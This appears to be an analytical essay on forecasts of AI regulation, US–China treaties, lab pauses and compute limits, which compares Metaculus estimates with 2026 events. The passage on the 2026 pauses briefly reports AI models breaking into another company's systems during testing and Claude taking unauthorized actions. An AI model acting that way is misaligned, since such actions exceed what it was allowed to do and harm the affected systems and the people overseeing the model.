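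A narrow cybersecurity requirement is probably also easier to pass, since protecting models from theft is easier to support than a general safety regime, and a short security clause can be added to a larger bill. The FRONTIER Act would probably satisfy the cybersecurity question too, since it would require large developers to explain how they protect their models from theft.

In October 2025, the margin of the page for Schoenegger's question on the EU AI Act showed a 10% chance of a cybersecurity law and a 2% chance of any federal bill on AI regulation, both before 2026. A narrow law can't be more likely than a broad category that includes it, so at least one of these forecasts was wrong unless a cybersecurity law doesn't count as AI regulation. They may be inconsistent because different people answered the two questions.

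Even stranger, 64 forecasters in September 2025 gave a 72% chance that a new US law before 2028 would regulate powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed models. On the same page, the forecast for mandatory safety checks was 35%, even with a later deadline. Congress could restrict open models without requiring safety checks, but it's hard to see why that would be twice as likely.

Forecasters have also been too optimistic about cybersecurity before. In October 2024 the question *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*, by will_aldred and Lawrence, stood at 83% for a law before 2030 and 54% for the version with a 2026 deadline. A year later the 2026 estimate had fallen to 10%, but by June 2026 the 2030 estimate had risen slightly, to 85%. Because less time remained, the implied chance of a law passing in a given year rose more, from about 29%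 (83% over five and a quarter years) to about 42% (85% over three and a half years). The government's new concern about AI and cyberattacks, visible in the June order, could justify some of that increase, but many of the 59 forecasters may also simply not have updated.

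## How likely do forecasters think a treaty or a pause is?

Metaculus forecasters think a treaty on AI is unlikely in the next few years, and they gave even lower odds to a pause by the leading companies before 2026. In June 2026 they put the chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 at 9%. Estimates for 2040 and 2050 reach 40% or 50%, but nobody will know how accurate those are for many years.

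### The 2023 workshop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in work on the most powerful AI models. It collected more than 25,000 signatures in five weeks. The Metaculus question *At the end of May 2023, will these individuals' signature be in* covered five executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It resolved No for all five because none of them had signed.

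Metaculus and the institute then held a two-day workshop on policies that might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe (Aldred, 2023, *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*). The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 and asked experts which developments would lead towards each. They then wrote questions about government policies and agreements between labs that could affect the most important of these developments. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one of Metaculus's professional forecasters answered the questions. About 20 people took part, but a typical question had only five or six forecasts, and Aldred warns against treating the numbers as authoritative.

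Forecasters gave a median probability of 50% that three of the largest labs would issue a joint statement before 2027 committing to limit the development or deployment of AI capabilities. They gave 16% to a US–China treaty by 2030 that would make each country's large training runs transparent to the other. They gave 8.5% to the US president publicly opposing an AI race by 2025, and 5% to the Chinese president doing so. One scenario included an international agency that stops anyone from building a rival to a single, jointly governed superintelligent system, but Aldred reports no probability for it.

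Participants gave a 15% chance that the US would limit computing capacity by 2027, and the same chance that it would require reporting of large training runs by 2026. Biden required this reporting within six months, in an executive order that Trump later repealed. Events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, so this is only weak evidence that the group forecast badly.

Participants also thought a "warning shot" would make US computing limits much more likely. They put the chance of limits by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first and at 10% if it didn't. To count as a moderate catastrophe, a disaster only had to lead at least one head of state or senior minister from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants thought there was an 80% chance of one by 2030.

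### Signing a treaty and being bound by it

Two Metaculus questions concern a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) asks whether such a treaty will bind the US and China. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks only whether both countries will have signed one. The most recent figures for both questions come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of questions captured between August and October 2025.

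| Question and date of capture | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being party, October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% | Not shown |
| Being party, July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% | Not shown |
| Being party, August–October 2025 | 16% | 25% | Not shown | 22 |
| Signing, December 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% | Not shown |
| Signing, January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% | 19 |
| Signing, August–October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% | 26 |

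A country normally signs a treaty before it ratifies it and becomes a party, so signing by a given date should be at least as likely as being a party by that date. (Countries can join some existing treaties without signing them, but that is unlikely for two powers that would have to negotiate the text themselves.) The estimates are consistent with this rule in every year.

The forecasts also imply how likely a signed treaty is to be ratified. In late 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that both countries would sign a treaty by 2030 and a 20% chance that both would be party to one by then. In effect, they gave a signed treaty a 57% chance of binding both countries by the deadline. That share is no higher for later deadlines, at 52% for 2035 and 53% for 2040. If the only obstacle were the time that ratification takes, the share should rise, because a treaty signed in 2031 would have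 most of a decade to be ratified before the 2040 deadline. Forecasters seem to expect that some treaties would be signed and never ratified, which is reasonable when two-thirds of the US Senate has to approve. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it.

However, few people answered the two questions, and they may not have been the same people. The signing question had 19 forecasters on Metaculus in January 2025, and only seven more joined before the last capture. Over the same period, the estimate for 2040 fell from 71% to 50%. The passing of a few months should have lowered it by only two or three points. Seven newcomers with low forecasts could explain most of the remaining drop, even if nobody changed their mind. The estimate for being party by 2030 fell from 20% to 16%, which is close to what the passing of time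 alone would produce.

### An agreement to limit frontier AI

The 9% estimate from June 2026 is for a stricter question and comes from a larger group of 144 forecasters. That same month, 110 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 5% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty before 2030 limiting artificial general intelligence (AI that could do nearly any intellectual work as well as a person).

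These figures can be consistent with a 26% chance of signing a treaty by 2030, because a treaty that let each country inspect the other's training runs would count as "monitoring" AI development without limiting it. But forecasters would then have to think such inspections much more likely than any limit. A simpler explanation is that the 26 people on the older question were more optimistic than the 144 on the newer one. The 9% is the better single estimate because it is more recent and comes from more forecasters.

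It is unknown whether the 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping moved these estimates. The two leaders met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, but the last surviving estimates are from June, and there are none from earlier in the year to compare them with.

Each meeting between Trump and Xi produced more than the last. The May talks covered AI guardrails but ended with nothing signed, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September the US and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 19 November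 they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Those guardrails would not settle either kind of question as Yes, because neither government has published a treaty for the other to sign, and an unspecified guardrail doesn't limit frontier development. The most concrete result from Shenzhen concerned the military. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would restrict how armed forces use AI, but companies could still build more capable models. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained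 how the agreement would work.

Biden and Xi set a precedent in 2024 when they both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though Brookings, a US think tank, points out that this was not a formal agreement. A question about an "agreement" rather than a treaty leaves more room for dispute, but the agreement would still have to limit frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that clearly would, since it calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely.

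The two governments are far from that. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. Bessent also said that US labs needed to keep their technological lead, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement to slow them down. The incident channel and the dialogue may make a later agreement easier, but they are weak grounds for a forecast far above 9%. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

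### Pauses, joint commitments and legal limits

Metaculus has also asked about voluntary restraint by companies and limits set by the US government. The table gives the earliest and latest surviving estimates, with the number of forecasters in brackets.

| Event | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a safety pause on all training runs above a certain size before 2026 | 5%, October 2024 (82) | 0.1%, November 2025 (133) | Almost certainly No |
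| Three or more frontier labs jointly commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 | 17.2%, December 2024 (53) | 0.5%, November 2025 (59) | No |
| US limits on computing capacity before 2026 | 1%, March 2025 (38) | 0.1%, October 2025 (80) | No |
| Head of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet commits to limits on AI autonomy before 2027 | 22%, October 2025 (47) | 10%, July 2026 (96) | Open |
| US limits on computing capacity before 2050 | 41.9%, February 2025 (101) | 39.9%, June 2026 (106) | Open |

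Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) was at 2.5% with 85 forecasters by mid-2025, half its value in October 2024. No surviving copy shows how it resolved. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal a pause in advanced training, after OpenAI. Both pauses came in the summer of 2026. Forecasters were right to doubt an earlier version of the question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), which asked whether the same three labs would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. It resolved No for each lab.

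OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training about seven months after the main question closed. During an internal test, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

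Even OpenAI's pause may not have counted. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, reproduces the criteria. The pause can be of any length, but the lab must cite safety and the pause must cover all training runs above a certain size. OpenAI cited safety but stopped one type of training on certain models, although someone could argue that holding back the largest run amounts to a size limit. Anthropic's pause would have failed the size requirement because it depended on how risky the training environment was.

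Looser wording makes it much easier for an event to count as a pause. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* shows a real-money market on whether OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI would pause "any AI research training or development" for safety before 2027. Traders put the chance at 13% in June 2026, and by August OpenAI seems to have met those terms with a partial pause.

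Forecasters became steadily less hopeful about joint restraint. The workshop had given a 50% chance of a joint statement before 2027. The public question, Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), had an earlier deadline and was at 17.2% by December 2024 and 10% by mid-2025. Its wording is open to dispute. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy models if they could not keep the models' severe risks within limits. That sounds like a joint commitment to constrain capabilities, but the question stayed open and resolved No.

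The labs' most prominent joint effort of 2026 also falls short. In July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Only OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, one fewer than the three needed, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* supports a verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing across the industry, but this is a request for a future commitment.

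Forecasters thought restraint would go along with slower progress. In a conditional question with only 15 forecasters, the median date for artificial general intelligence was May 2030 if three labs made a joint commitment before 2026, and April 2028 if they didn't. In another, 12 forecasters expected AI that can develop AI software to arrive 15 months later with US computing limits than without them. As with other conditional forecasts, the policy wouldn't necessarily be the cause of the delay.

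The forecast for Metaculus' *Will the CEO of OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet (Google) publicly commit* fell from 22% to 10% in about nine months, probably because less time was left rather than because forecasters lost confidence. With a constant chance per month, the shorter time left would have lowered it to about 9%. The page says that a highly visible incident could prompt commitments, which is a reason for a higher forecast, and lists the push towards more autonomous AI as a reason for a lower one. The question doesn't cover Anthropic, so a pledge by its CEO, Dario Amodei, would not count.

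### Is politics harder to forecast than technology?

Technical progress comes from the work of thousands of people and often follows a trend that forecasters can extend. A treaty or a pause is harder to forecast because it can depend on a handful of leaders and there are few similar cases to learn from. The AI Futures Project, for example, runs exercises based on AI 2027, its scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. Participants act out the story from the last point where the project thinks its predictions are fairly robust. The project expects major governments to consider "extreme moves" soon after that, and the exercises go in different directions. In some, the governments do little and leave power to the leading company.

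The best argument against expecting a treaty or a computing limit is that politics usually moves slowly. Treaties take years to negotiate, and someone who always bet against either would have done very well so far. By contrast, forecasters have made large errors about technology, as they did with the Millennium Prize problems.

The reply is convincing for deadlines a year or two away, but much weaker for 2040. By then, what governments do about AI will depend on what AI can do and what has gone wrong, so a political forecast has all the uncertainty of a technical one, plus uncertainty about how governments will respond. A small example came in the summer of 2026, when a security incident that few people could have predicted led to pauses that traders had thought unlikely.

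Hardly any long-range questions have resolved, so past results can't settle the matter for them. The question on being party to a treaty has one resolved part, for 2025. The crowd earned a baseline score of 98.2 on it, but it did so by giving a treaty by then about a 1% chance, as almost anyone would have. Similarly, Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023) was already at 1% in March 2025, nine months before the deadline.

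Forecasts on Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022) are hard to test early. In February 2025 the middle half of them ranged from 22% to 60%. Suppose that in June 2026 one forecaster says 40% and another says 10%, and that both think limits are equally likely in every year until 2050. The first must then expect a 93% chance of no limits before 2030, and the second a 98% chance. If 2030 arrives without limits, the result will favour the second forecaster by a ratio of only about 1.06 to 1. Limits before 2030 would be far more informative, because they are almost five times as likely on the first forecast as on the second. If no limits are imposed, both forecasters have to wait until 2050 for a final score, which gives them little reason to revisit the question. Only five people joined it between February 2025 and June 2026.
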